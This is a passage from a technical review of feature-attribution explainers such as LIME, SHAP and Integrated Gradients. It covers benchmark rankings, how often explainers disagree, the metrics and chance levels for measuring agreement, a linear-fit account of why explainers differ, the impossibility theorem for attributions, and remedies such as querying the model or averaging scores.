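The table covers only existing explainers and leaves out CAGE, VTRACE and the random baselines. The best explainer in each row is only the best of those tested. For example, M4 didn't include SHAP, and Yuan and colleagues didn't include Integrated Gradients.

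| Study | Data | Models | Metric | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Tables: credit records | Logistic regression | PGI | LIME, gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients (tied) | SHAP |
| Pereira and colleagues | Tables: 32 data sets | Logistic regression, random forest, XGBoost | Selectivity | Feature ablation, narrowly | KernelSHAP, narrowly |
| Li and colleagues | Text: film reviews | Five BERT-type models | Combined score | LIME on two, Integrated Gradients on two, BT on one | SmoothGrad on all |
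| Walker and Ewetz | Text: arithmetic problems | Llama 3 8B, Qwen 3 8B | Deletion | Context length probing | Attention × IG (tied with Integrated Gradients on Llama) |
| Li and colleagues | Images: 5,000 photographs | Five convolutional networks | Combined score | Integrated Gradients on three, SmoothGrad on one, Grad-CAM on one | Grad-CAM on three, SmoothGrad on two |
| Li and colleagues | Images: the same photographs | Four vision transformers | Combined score | BT on all | Integrated Gradients on two, GA on two |
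| Yuan and colleagues | Images with questions: MMStar | Qwen3-VL-8B | Deletion, patches only | AttnLRP | HETA, which uses second derivatives |

The scores behind these rankings can't be compared across studies, because a feature may be a column in one study and a whole sentence in another, and the studies alter features in different ways. M4's combined scores also can't be compared between the models it tests, because each score is relative to the other explainers tested on the same model.

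### Three common claims

Neither table benchmark supports treating SHAP as the safe choice for tables, and SHAP was no more reliable than LIME in Spieker and colleagues' tests. But these tests mostly measure what happens when features change, whereas SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and a reference among the features. A lender who needs that division has a reason to use SHAP.

In M4, LIME was not poor on text for BERT-type classifiers, at least on tests that mask words. It did badly on text in the LIME-LLM experiments and in Hase and Bansal's study, but those tested plausibility and usefulness. How well LIME explains models that write answers remains an open question, because Walker and Ewetz left out surrogate methods such as LIME.

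For gradient methods on images, the type of network matters more than the type of data. On convolutional networks, M4's three image explainers all used gradients, and all did far better than random scores on most metrics. On vision transformers, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad usually did worse than BT. AttnLRP, the best existing method for patches on Qwen3-VL-8B, also uses a backward pass, but with rules designed for transformers.

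## How often explainers disagree

To check an explanation, people often run a second explainer on the same prediction and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explainers at US technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used more than one explainer per prediction, and 21 had often found that explainers disagreed in some way.

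The interviewees did not count different raw scores as disagreement. All but one said that scores from different explainers aren't comparable, because each explainer defines its scores differently. They looked for four other differences:

- Top features: the two explanations list different features among the most important ones (21 of 25).
- Sign: a top feature raises the prediction in one explanation and lowers it in the other (19).
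- Order: the top features come in a different order (18).
- Relative order: the explanations disagree about which of two particular features matters more, such as salary or credit score (16).

One interviewee had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal. In one, a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal, and in the other, the bankruptcy counted against refusal. The interviewee would have trusted the model based on the first explanation but not the second.

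### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures, all of which rise with agreement. Four of them compare the top-k features of two explanations:

- Feature agreement: the number of features that appear in both lists, divided by k.
- Rank agreement: the number of features that hold the same position in both lists, divided by k.
- Sign agreement: the number of features that appear in both lists with the same sign, divided by k.
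- Signed rank agreement: the number of features with the same position and the same sign, divided by k.

Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement compare how two explanations order all the features or a set that the user selects. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

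In the running example, income, low debt and credit history score (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) by occlusion and (0.25, 0.25, 0.3) by Shapley value. If tied features share their average rank, the ranks are (1.5, 1.5, 3) for occlusion and (2.5, 2.5, 1) for Shapley. Subtracting the mean rank of 2 gives (−0.5, −0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0.5, −1). These have opposite signs and equal sizes, so the rank correlation is −1, the lowest possible value, even though both sets of scores are correct by their own definitions.

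The top-k measures depend heavily on k. Putting income before debt in both lists gives:

| Measure | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign agreement | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feature agreement is always 1 when k equals the number of features. Pairwise rank agreement is 1/3, because the two explanations agree only on the relative order of income and debt. Breaking the tie this way also changes the rank correlation from −1 to −0.5, so the treatment of ties can matter when there are few features.

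### What chance alone would give

If one explainer ranks n features at random, each feature in the other explainer's top k has a k/n chance of being in the random top k, so the expected feature agreement is k/n. Each also has a 1/n chance of landing in the same position, so the expected rank agreement is 1/n for any k. If the signs are also random, with positive and negative equally likely, the expected values of the two signed measures are half as large.

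Krishna and colleagues used k = 5 for COMPAS, a table with seven columns, and k = 11 for AG News, a set of news texts. They chose 11 because it was 25% of the average text length, which implies an average of about 44 words.

| Measure | Chance level | COMPAS (k = 5, n = 7) | AG News (k = 11, n = 44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | k/n | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Rank agreement | 1/n | 0.14 | 0.02 |
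| Sign agreement | k/(2n) | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Signed rank agreement | 1/(2n) | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Rank correlation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Two lists of five features chosen from the same seven must share at least three, so feature agreement on COMPAS can't fall below 0.6. A feature agreement of 0.7 would be no better than chance on COMPAS but far above chance on AG News.

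### Results on tables, text and images

The experiments used six explainers: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Two of the datasets were tables. COMPAS contains records of 4,937 criminal defendants, and the models predicted whether a commercial program had rated each defendant a high or low risk of reoffending. German Credit describes 1,000 loan applicants in 20 columns. For text, an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads words in sequence, sorted AG News texts into four topics. For images, the researchers explained the predictions of ResNet-18, a network trained on ImageNet, for 1,449 photographs. They used enough samples that adding more would not change the explanations much, so sampling noise should account for little of the disagreement.

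On COMPAS, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. But the gradient and SmoothGrad both disagreed strongly with the other two. For the neural network, ten of the 15 pairs of explainers had a negative rank correlation on multiple defendants. Rank agreement fell as k increased. Since its chance level doesn't depend on k, the explainers evidently agreed more about the first positions than later ones.

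When the researchers compared the same share of features on both datasets, rank agreement was lower on German Credit than on COMPAS. They suggest this is because more features can be ordered in more ways. The chance level shows part of this effect, as it is 0.05 for German Credit's 20 features and 0.14 for COMPAS's seven.

On AG News, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs, so on average at most about one of the 11 words in each list held the same position in both. Rank agreement can be this low even when two lists are similar. If one explainer puts an extra word at the top of an otherwise identical list, every other word moves down a place, and rank agreement is 0 although the lists share ten of their 11 words. The gradient and gradient-times-input methods had a feature agreement of 0.61, well above the chance level of 0.25. LIME's rank correlation with the other explainers was 0.4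 to 0.6, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP.

On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored superpixels, agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank agreement of 0.85. The gradient methods scored single pixels, and the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Sarpong and Commey summarise the study as finding median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people treat as interchangeable, which doesn't fit the LIME and KernelSHAP result.

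### Is disagreement worse on text than on tables?

Krishna and colleagues observed more disagreement on text than on tables and suggested that it might grow with the number of features. Their main experiments can't establish the cause, because several things changed together:

| Data | Features | Models | Explainers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 7 columns | Logistic regression, neural network, two tree ensembles | All six, but only LIME and KernelSHAP on the trees |
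| German Credit | 20 columns | The same four types | The same |
| AG News | About 44 words | LSTM | All six |
| Photographs | Superpixels | ResNet-18 | LIME and KernelSHAP |
| Photographs | Pixels | ResNet-18 | The four gradient methods |

The gap between 0.90 and 0.001 in the last two rows could come from the size of the features, the choice of explainers or both, but not from the type of data, because both rows use the same photographs and the same network. The superpixels were objects that people had outlined in the photographs, so each picture probably had only a few. An image with four superpixels has 16 possible masks, and LIME and KernelSHAP can easily try them all. The explanations barely changed after 50 samples, which is consistent with each picture having few superpixels.

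Two noisy maps can have a near-zero correlation over thousands of pixels and still highlight the same object, because they can rank neighbouring pixels differently while giving high scores to the same region. In the M4 benchmark, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad both did far better than random scores on ResNet-50.

A further experiment in the journal version of the paper (2024) kept the data type and the kind of model fixed. The researchers trained neural networks on four tables with 7 to 128 columns and found no drastic change in disagreement between them. But on the largest table, LIME and KernelSHAP had a substantially lower rank correlation with the other explainers, so the number of features may matter more for some explainers than for others. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found a weak tendency for agreement to fall as tables get wider (a correlation of −0.25),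 but it compared explanations of different models rather than different explainers on one model.

In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) ran the opposite experiment, keeping the texts fixed and changing the model. They trained two kinds of network, a BiLSTM (which reads a text in both directions) and DistilBERT, on five data sets. Two contained film reviews, and the other three contained pairs of sentences or questions for tasks such as deciding whether one sentence contradicted the other. They explained 500 test examples from each data set with LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP.

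One study measured agreement between explainers with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two explainers rank in the same order minus the share they rank in the opposite order. The average τ was 0.43 on a BiLSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT, excluding comparisons between an explainer and its own SHAP version. On average, two explainers ranked about 71% of word pairs in the same order on the BiLSTM and 55% on DistilBERT, compared with 50% expected by chance.

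| Explainers | Data | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | Short film-review sentences | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | Longer film reviews | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | Short film-review sentences | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | Longer film reviews | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | Pairs of questions | 0.21 | 0.14 |

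Two explainers can agree strongly on one network and hardly at all on another, even when the sentences are the same. This is good evidence that disagreement isn't just a property of the text. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because DistilBERT splits some words into fragments, so the features change along with the model. Agreement also varied by task. On the BiLSTM, it averaged 0.42 for single texts and 0.23 for pairs when the researchers included attention weights in the comparison.

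The two versions of SHAP, one based on Integrated Gradients and the other on DeepLIFT, had an average τ of only 0.28 with each other. A report that names its explainer only as "SHAP" therefore leaves out the version, which can change the ranking.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Jain and Wallace used low correlations with other explainers as evidence against attention weights, and later researchers presented higher correlations as an improvement. Neely and colleagues object to these comparisons because no explainer is known to be right, so none can serve as the standard. Several rankings may also be equally faithful. If two words together create a contradiction, there may be no correct way to rank them, just as there is none for income and debt in the loan model.

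They conclude that correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar, unless the correct ranking is known. Xie and Al-Moubayed's later experiment on GPT-2 supports this, because the explainers they tested agreed far more with one another than with the measured effects.

Some applied studies still treat agreement between explainers as confirmation. In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, SHAP and LIME ranked the same three features highest (the heart's pumping capacity, diabetes and age). The study presents this as strong evidence that these are the core predictors whichever explainer is used. The match is unlikely to be chance, since two random sets of three features out of ten would be identical only once in 120 tries. But both explainers could share the same error, and agreement about which features the model uses doesn't show that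 those features cause heart failure.

### Newer results on transformers

Explainers still disagree on newer text models. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compared five explainers on DeBERTa-v3, a 2021 relative of BERT. The model sorted medical abstracts into five categories without training on that task. The study used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap between the top 20 tokens from each pair of explainers.

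The average index was 0.27, which means that two lists of equal length share about 43% of their tokens. Two random lists of 20 from a 200-token abstract would share about 10%, for an index of 0.05. SHAP and LIME had the highest average, 0.31, and SHAP and a method that multiplies attention by its gradient had the lowest, 0.19. (Some of the published values, such as 0.529, are impossible for two lists of exactly 20 tokens, so the lists probably contained fewer distinct ones.)

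Agreement was highest for the abstract on tumours, at 0.33, and lowest for the abstract from a vague category of general conditions, at 0.17. The model was right on 86% of tumour abstracts but only 6% of general ones, and Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that explainers agree more when the model is more certain. That is plausible, but they compared the explainers on only one abstract per category, so the low value may reflect that particular text.

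Explainers also tend to favour different token positions and types. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and a 2024 successor, ModernBERT, on artificial sequences with random labels, so neither a token's position nor its type carried any information. On ModernBERT, the gradient strongly favoured the beginning of the sequence, while Integrated Gradients was more balanced across positions but gave more importance to full stops than to commas.

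There is less evidence on models that write answers. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, point out that the amount of computing that attribution requires has held back large studies. They compared the features behind a model's answer with those behind its written explanation of that answer, instead of comparing explainers. Rank correlation indicated a match more reliably than cosine similarity, which uses the scores themselves. This fits the interviewees' preference for ranks over raw values.

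### Newer results on medical and credit data

Several recent studies compare SHAP with LIME on tabular data. Conti and colleagues compared the top four features for each patient in two medical data sets. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* compared the top five for each stage of the disease, and *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) compared the top ten on German Credit. *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models* compared complete rankings of 31 features from eye-movement recordings.

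| Data | Model | Measure | SHAP and LIME | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Logistic regression | Feature agreement, top 4 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Heart disease | Random forest | Feature agreement, top 4 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Hepatitis C | Random forest | Feature agreement, top 5 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Hepatitis C | Logistic regression | Feature agreement, top 5 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| German Credit | Tree-based | Feature agreement, top 10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
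| Eye movements | Random forest | Rank correlation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Eye movements | Single decision tree | Rank correlation | 0.24 | 0 |

The chance levels for feature agreement assume that the researchers used the standard versions of the data sets, with 8, 13, 12 and 20 columns respectively. If they did, two random top-ten lists for German Credit would share five features on average, so an overlap of six is only one above chance. Agreement can also vary widely between models trained on the same data set, as the rows for hepatitis C and eye movements show.

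The same calculation applies to Conti and colleagues' own explainer, CID. On the heart data, its feature agreement with the other explainers was 0.33 to 0.35, close to the chance level of 0.31. They describe CID as complementary to existing methods, but a random ranking would look complementary by this measure too. Their tests of comprehensiveness and sufficiency are better evidence for CID.

Two explainers can choose nearly the same features but rank them differently. In the credit-risk study *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features. They put 20 of the 28 pairs of shared features in the same order (Kendall's τ = 0.43), but with so few features, this result is also compatible with no real correlation (p = 0.18). LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh with SHAP. The study compared rankings for the model as a whole. If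 the same difference appeared for an individual applicant, a lender who had to name one main reason would give a different one depending on the explainer.

*Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* found the least agreement. The highest rank correlation among SHAP, LIME and permutation importance was 0.11. Permutation importance's disagreement with LIME is less surprising, because it measures how much a model's accuracy falls over a whole test set when one column is shuffled, while LIME explains a single prediction.

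LIME's random sampling can cause part of any measured disagreement. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reran LIME and SHAP on the same inputs and found that LIME's scores varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. Changing only the random seed altered LIME's rankings more than changing only how the data represented age. Comparing one run of LIME with one of SHAP therefore can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the methods themselves.

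### How people choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Each participant saw five pairs, each explaining a neural network's prediction for one COMPAS defendant. In 68% of their answers, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Everyone who compared the gradient with SmoothGrad saw at least some agreement, and everyone who compared the gradient with Integrated Gradients saw disagreement. Both findings match the measured results.

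The researchers selected the examples, so the 68% isn't an estimate of how often explanations conflict in practice. According to the main text, they chose examples to show various levels of agreement, but an appendix describes choosing, for each pair of explainers, the defendant on whom their rankings correlated best. If the appendix is right, people saw disagreement even in the most favourable cases.

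Participants who saw any disagreement then said which explanation they would rely on. In 38% of cases they answered "it depends", often because they wanted more information or trusted neither. In the other cases, they clearly favoured some explainers. Industry participants chose KernelSHAP in about 80% of the disagreements that involved it, and academics chose it in about 60%.

| Chosen explainer | Common reasons |
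|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | It suits tables (36%), it is familiar (25%) |
| LIME | It suits tables (54%), it is familiar or easy to interpret (15%) |
| Integrated Gradients | Its paper is better (86%) |
| SmoothGrad | The chart looked right or the gradient seemed unstable (58%), its paper is newer or better (33%) |

Most of these reasons concern the explainer's reputation rather than whether it described this network correctly. Picking the chart that looks right is choosing by plausibility, which academics did more often than people in industry (40% of their reasons, compared with 26%). The benchmarks in the previous section also give little support to the belief that SHAP suits tables best.

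The researchers then asked how participants resolved disagreements in their daily work. Of the 14 who answered, seven (50%) used rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite explainer or one with a well-documented package. Five (36%) didn't know or had no method, and two (14%) would measure fidelity. With so few respondents, the percentages are rough estimates. The two who would measure fidelity would still have to choose a metric, and the metrics give conflicting results.

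## Why explainers disagree, and what can be done about it

Explainers disagree mainly because they summarise different parts of a model's behaviour. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju showed in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight common explainers all fit a linear formula to the model, as LIME does explicitly, and report its coefficients as scores. The explainers differ in their neighbourhood, which is the set of altered inputs on which the formula should match the model, and in their loss, which measures the mismatch.

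### Eight explainers as linear fits

Two kinds of loss cover all eight explainers. Squared error compares the formula's output with the model's. Gradient matching compares their slopes.

| Explainer | Neighbourhood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME (LIME with noisy values instead of on/off features) | The input plus random noise | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | The input plus random noise | Gradient matching |
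| Gradient | The same, as the noise shrinks to zero | Gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | The input multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient times input | The same, with the number very close to 1 | Gradient matching |
| LIME | Random on/off masks, mostly near the input | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | Random on/off masks, with KernelSHAP's weights | Squared error |
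| Occlusion | One feature removed at a time | Squared error |

Integrated Gradients, the least obvious case, averages the gradient along a line. That average is the single slope with the smallest squared error relative to the gradients along the line.

The table also fits the two groups of methods that Krishna and colleagues found on COMPAS. The gradient and SmoothGrad add noise to the input, while gradient times input and Integrated Gradients multiply the input by a number.

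The account doesn't cover every explainer. Occlusion fits only if the formula approximates the drop in output instead of the output. DeepLIFT and LRP don't fit, because their scores can depend on how a network is built as well as on what it computes. Han and colleagues also exclude Grad-CAM, which they class with explainers whose scores can be independent of the model. That seems to conflict with the scrambling test, in which Grad-CAM's maps changed substantially.

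### No explainer fits every neighbourhood

A linear formula can't match a non-linear model everywhere. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear formula can achieve over all inputs. In their "no free lunch" theorem, Han and colleagues prove that, however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. To do so, they find the input where the explanation is most wrong and choose a neighbourhood that stretches from the original input to that one.

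In the loan model, d is 0.125. The scores (0.25, 0.25, 0.3) reach this limit if the formula starts from −0.025, and its output is then off by exactly 0.125 for all eight possible applicants. The occlusion scores give the exact output for the applicant's nearest neighbours but are off by 0.5 at the baseline.

The theorem is a modest result, since it mostly restates that the model isn't linear, and the neighbourhood where an explainer performs badly may contain inputs that nobody cares about. In practice, it means that no explainer can be called the best until the user specifies a neighbourhood.

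Han and colleagues' experiment with a neural network that predicted life expectancy illustrates this. They altered the features that each explainer ranked lowest, which should barely change the output. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

To choose between explainers, they propose a rule called model recovery: if the model is itself linear, the explanation should return its coefficients. For the model 2x at x = 3, the gradient returns 2, but Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline returns 6. The rule leads to the following advice:

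- Continuous features: use the gradient, SmoothGrad or C-LIME, or a version of Integrated Gradients without the multiplication by the input.
- On/off features: use LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion.
- Features with several separate values: design a new explainer, because none of the eight is suitable.

Explainers that only switch features on or off can fail on features that aren't binary, because they never test the values in between. The function sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 2, so an explainer that compares only those two points finds no effect.

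However, the rule favours one kind of question. The 6 in the example is correct for someone asking how much the feature contributed compared with zero. A lender who must divide a score difference among its causes needs this number, not the coefficient.

### The running example in one table

The loan model has no sampling noise and its workings are fully known, yet it has produced many different attributions. Each row below results from a particular choice.

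| Explainer | Income | Low debt | Credit history | Choice behind the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | Average over all orders, from an all-zero baseline |
| Occlusion | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Remove each feature while the others are present |
| Adding one feature | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | Add each feature while the others are absent |
| Shapley values, other baseline | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | The baseline already has a steady income |
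| Marginal Shapley values | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | Compare with a population in which low debt is rare |
| LIME for tables, width 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.30 | Give nearby samples most of the weight |
| LIME for tables, default width | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Give distant samples more weight |
| LIME for text | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.21 | Always remove at least one word |
| Gradient | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Make only tiny changes |
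| Integrated Gradients | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | Change all features together, in a straight line |
| LRP (ε-rule) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Give the network's constants their own share |

Each of the three features ranks first, alone or tied, in at least one row. Some rows match only because of how this formula is written. If the joint term used the square of x1 instead of x1, all eight outputs would stay the same, but the gradient would no longer match occlusion, and Integrated Gradients would no longer match the Shapley values.

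### What the impossibility theorem says

Explainers answer different questions, which causes trouble mainly because users don't know which one their explainer answers. People often use an attribution to judge what the model would do if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines this use, and cites a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the overall survival result.

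The theorem has three premises:

- The explainer is complete and linear. Linear means here that, if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. SHAP in its marginal form and Integrated Gradients qualify.
- The model comes from a rich class. The class must include functions that behave in any way the user is considering near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.
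- The user wants to tell two behaviours of the model near the input apart, using only the attribution.

As a technical condition, the feature must also vary continuously, and the baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about.

Four small models show what goes wrong. Each has one feature, income, which ranges from 0 to 3, and the output follows straight lines between the values in the table. The applicant's income is 2, and the baseline is 0.

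| Model | Output at 0 | At 1 | At 2 | At 3 | Score at 2 | Effect of raising income from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.5 | Output rises |
| B | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.5 | Output falls |
| C | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.5 | No change |
| D | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0 | Output rises |

When income is the only feature, completeness requires its score to equal the model's output at 2 minus its output at 0. Income therefore scores 0.5 in models A, B and C, although each responds differently to a higher income. Models A and D are identical for incomes from 1 to 3 but have different scores. If we add a separate term for credit history to each model, linearity keeps the income scores the same, so the problem doesn't depend on having a single feature.

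Suppose a user must decide from the score whether a higher income raises or lowers the output, and says "raises" with probability p when the score is 0.5. The user is right about model A with probability p and about model B with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for someone who tossed a coin without looking at the score.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove this in general. They call the lowest chance of a correct answer among all models with one behaviour the specificity, and the lowest chance among all models with the other behaviour the sensitivity. Under the three premises, for any rule based on the attribution,

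specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Random guessing achieves equality, so no such rule can guarantee anything better.

The theorem isn't about disagreement between explainers. SHAP and Integrated Gradients could agree perfectly on models A and B, and the user would still have to guess. Surveys sometimes describe the theorem more loosely. Sarpong and Commey, for example, write that no explainer can satisfy a small set of reasonable properties at once, and that this makes disagreement unavoidable.

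### How strong are the premises?

The theorem doesn't cover the gradient, which isn't both complete and linear. At 2, the gradient is 0.25 for model A, −0.2 for model B and 0 for model C, so it distinguishes the three. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects whether the output responds to a small enough change. It can fail for larger changes, because model A's gradient at 2 would be the same if its output fell sharply above 2.1. LIME and SmoothGrad also fall outside the theorem, but they may still fail. The proof doesn't cover conditional Shapley values either, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for them.

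The second premise is easier to dispute. The theorem concerns the worst model in the class, and training on real data may rarely produce anything like model B. Bilodeau and colleagues respond with an average-case result. For simple functions of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, they state that the attribution at x = 1 has a different sign from the slope in 25% to 50% of cases. However, their proof assumes that the baseline values average zero, a condition missing from the stated result. With n = 2 and a baseline of 0.9, which meet the stated conditions, the signs would differ in only about 1% of cases.

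They also tested the explainers on trained networks, ten for each of five tables and three sets of small images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution could be used to tell the direction of the effect and whether it was large. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tables, but no explainer did well on the images, where each feature was a single pixel.

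SHAP probably failed to find the direction partly because the experiment took a high score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. That reading fails even for a linear model. If the coefficient is 2 and the applicant is one unit below average, her SHAP score is −2, although raising the feature would raise the output. Dividing the score by her difference from the average recovers the coefficient. The same problem may explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline, since no input can be below the minimum. Bilodeau and colleagues defend their reading as the one that applied studies use, so the experiment is a fair test of common practice but a weaker test of what information the scores contain.

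*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that for model classes as rich as neural networks and random forests, local explanations provide no tangible information unless someone also guarantees that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable. For example, suppose a model outputs 0.6 at an income of 2, where its gradient is 0.25. If the developer guarantees that the gradient stays the same up to an income of 2.5, the user knows that the output there is 0.725. Without the guarantee, it could be almost anything. The guarantee has to come from someone who has checked the model.

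*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that the theorem assumes complicated functions with many straight pieces. This objection is weak, because model B needs only one bend. The paper also wrongly criticizes Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear way forward. Its own theorems show that additive attributions fail on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scores for whole groups can succeed.

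The third premise limits the theorem most. A lender may only want to divide the difference between an applicant's score and a reference score among the features, without asking what would happen if a feature changed. Completeness is exactly the right property for this purpose. And few users have to rely on the attribution alone, because many can run the model.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model until the answer is clear. For example, to learn whether a higher income would raise the output, the user can enter a higher income and compare the outputs.

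Such queries need some limit on how suddenly the output can change, because otherwise an effect could hide between any two test points. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, the researchers show that n random queries detect an effect of size ε within a distance δ with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ

and never report an effect that doesn't exist. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough for a probability of 92%, though an effect confined to the very edge of the range could take about twice as many. The same limit on the output doesn't rescue complete and linear explainers, because the models that defeat them need no sudden jumps.

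The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features and the same settings, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection probability above 90% takes about 20,000 queries. That is feasible for a tabular model, and for the loan model eight queries are enough to answer every possible question. Running 20,000 queries on a large language model takes a lot of computation, and ten pixels or words are a small part of most images or texts.

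### Three views of disagreement

Some people regard disagreement between explainers as a fault to be removed. Their best argument is that a loan applicant receives only one notice, so if several explanations are defensible, the lender can pick the one that is hardest to contest. Shanklin and colleagues note the same danger in legal settings. Some disagreement is also plainly error. LIME can give contradictory explanations when the user changes only the random seed, even though the question has not changed.

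On the second view, explainers disagree because they compute different quantities. The loan table is the best evidence for this, since every row is correct by its own definition. Sarpong and Commey turn this idea into a procedure for investigating a disagreement. The user first checks that both explainers scored the same output and the same features, then compares their baselines and value functions, and then measures the approximation error of each using more samples. A difference counts as a real disagreement only if it remains after all three checks. By this standard, we should expect the gradient and KernelSHAP to give different results.

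This view can be used to excuse faulty explainers, because any explainer's output answers some question, even if only "what does this explainer output?" An explanation is useful only if the user can state in advance what question it answers, and wants the answer. The cancer-trial researchers wanted to know what would happen if a rule changed, and the theorem shows that their Shapley values could not guarantee an answer.

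The third view is that people should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, made the best-known case for this in 2019. She argued that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also argued that readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones on tables with meaningful columns, so high-stakes decisions rarely need opaque models.

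The loan model only partly supports Rudin's argument. Anyone can read its formula and see that income and low debt count only together, which is more useful to know than any row of scores. But the formula doesn't settle how much of the applicant's 0.9 is due to income. With a readable model, the lender can avoid this question in most conversations, but still has to rank the features for a notice that has room for only two reasons. Rudin's argument is also strongest for tables, because a short readable formula over raw pixels or words usually performs badly.

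### Averaging explainers and training for agreement

Averaging the scores of several explainers can reduce error. The infidelity of the averaged attribution is provably never higher than the explainers' average infidelity, because infidelity is a squared error and the explainers' errors partly cancel. In the loan model, averaging the occlusion scores and the Shapley values gives (0.375, 0.375, 0.3). Over all eight subsets, this average has an infidelity of 0.023, compared with 0.063 for occlusion and 0.031 for Shapley values.

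But the averaged score for income is neither the drop from removing income, which is 0.5, nor income's share of the gap, which is 0.25. The three scores add up to 1.05, so completeness is lost too. Averaging also preserves any error that all the explainers share. If they all use a black baseline, black pixels still score 0. Averaging is therefore a reasonable way to reduce noise across runs of one explainer, but a poor way to resolve disagreements between explainers with different purposes.

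Another remedy is to change the model. In 2023, Avi Schwarzschild and others trained models with a penalty that grows when two explainers disagree. On three data sets, this increased agreement on new inputs, even between explainers that the penalty didn't include, but there was a trade-off with accuracy.

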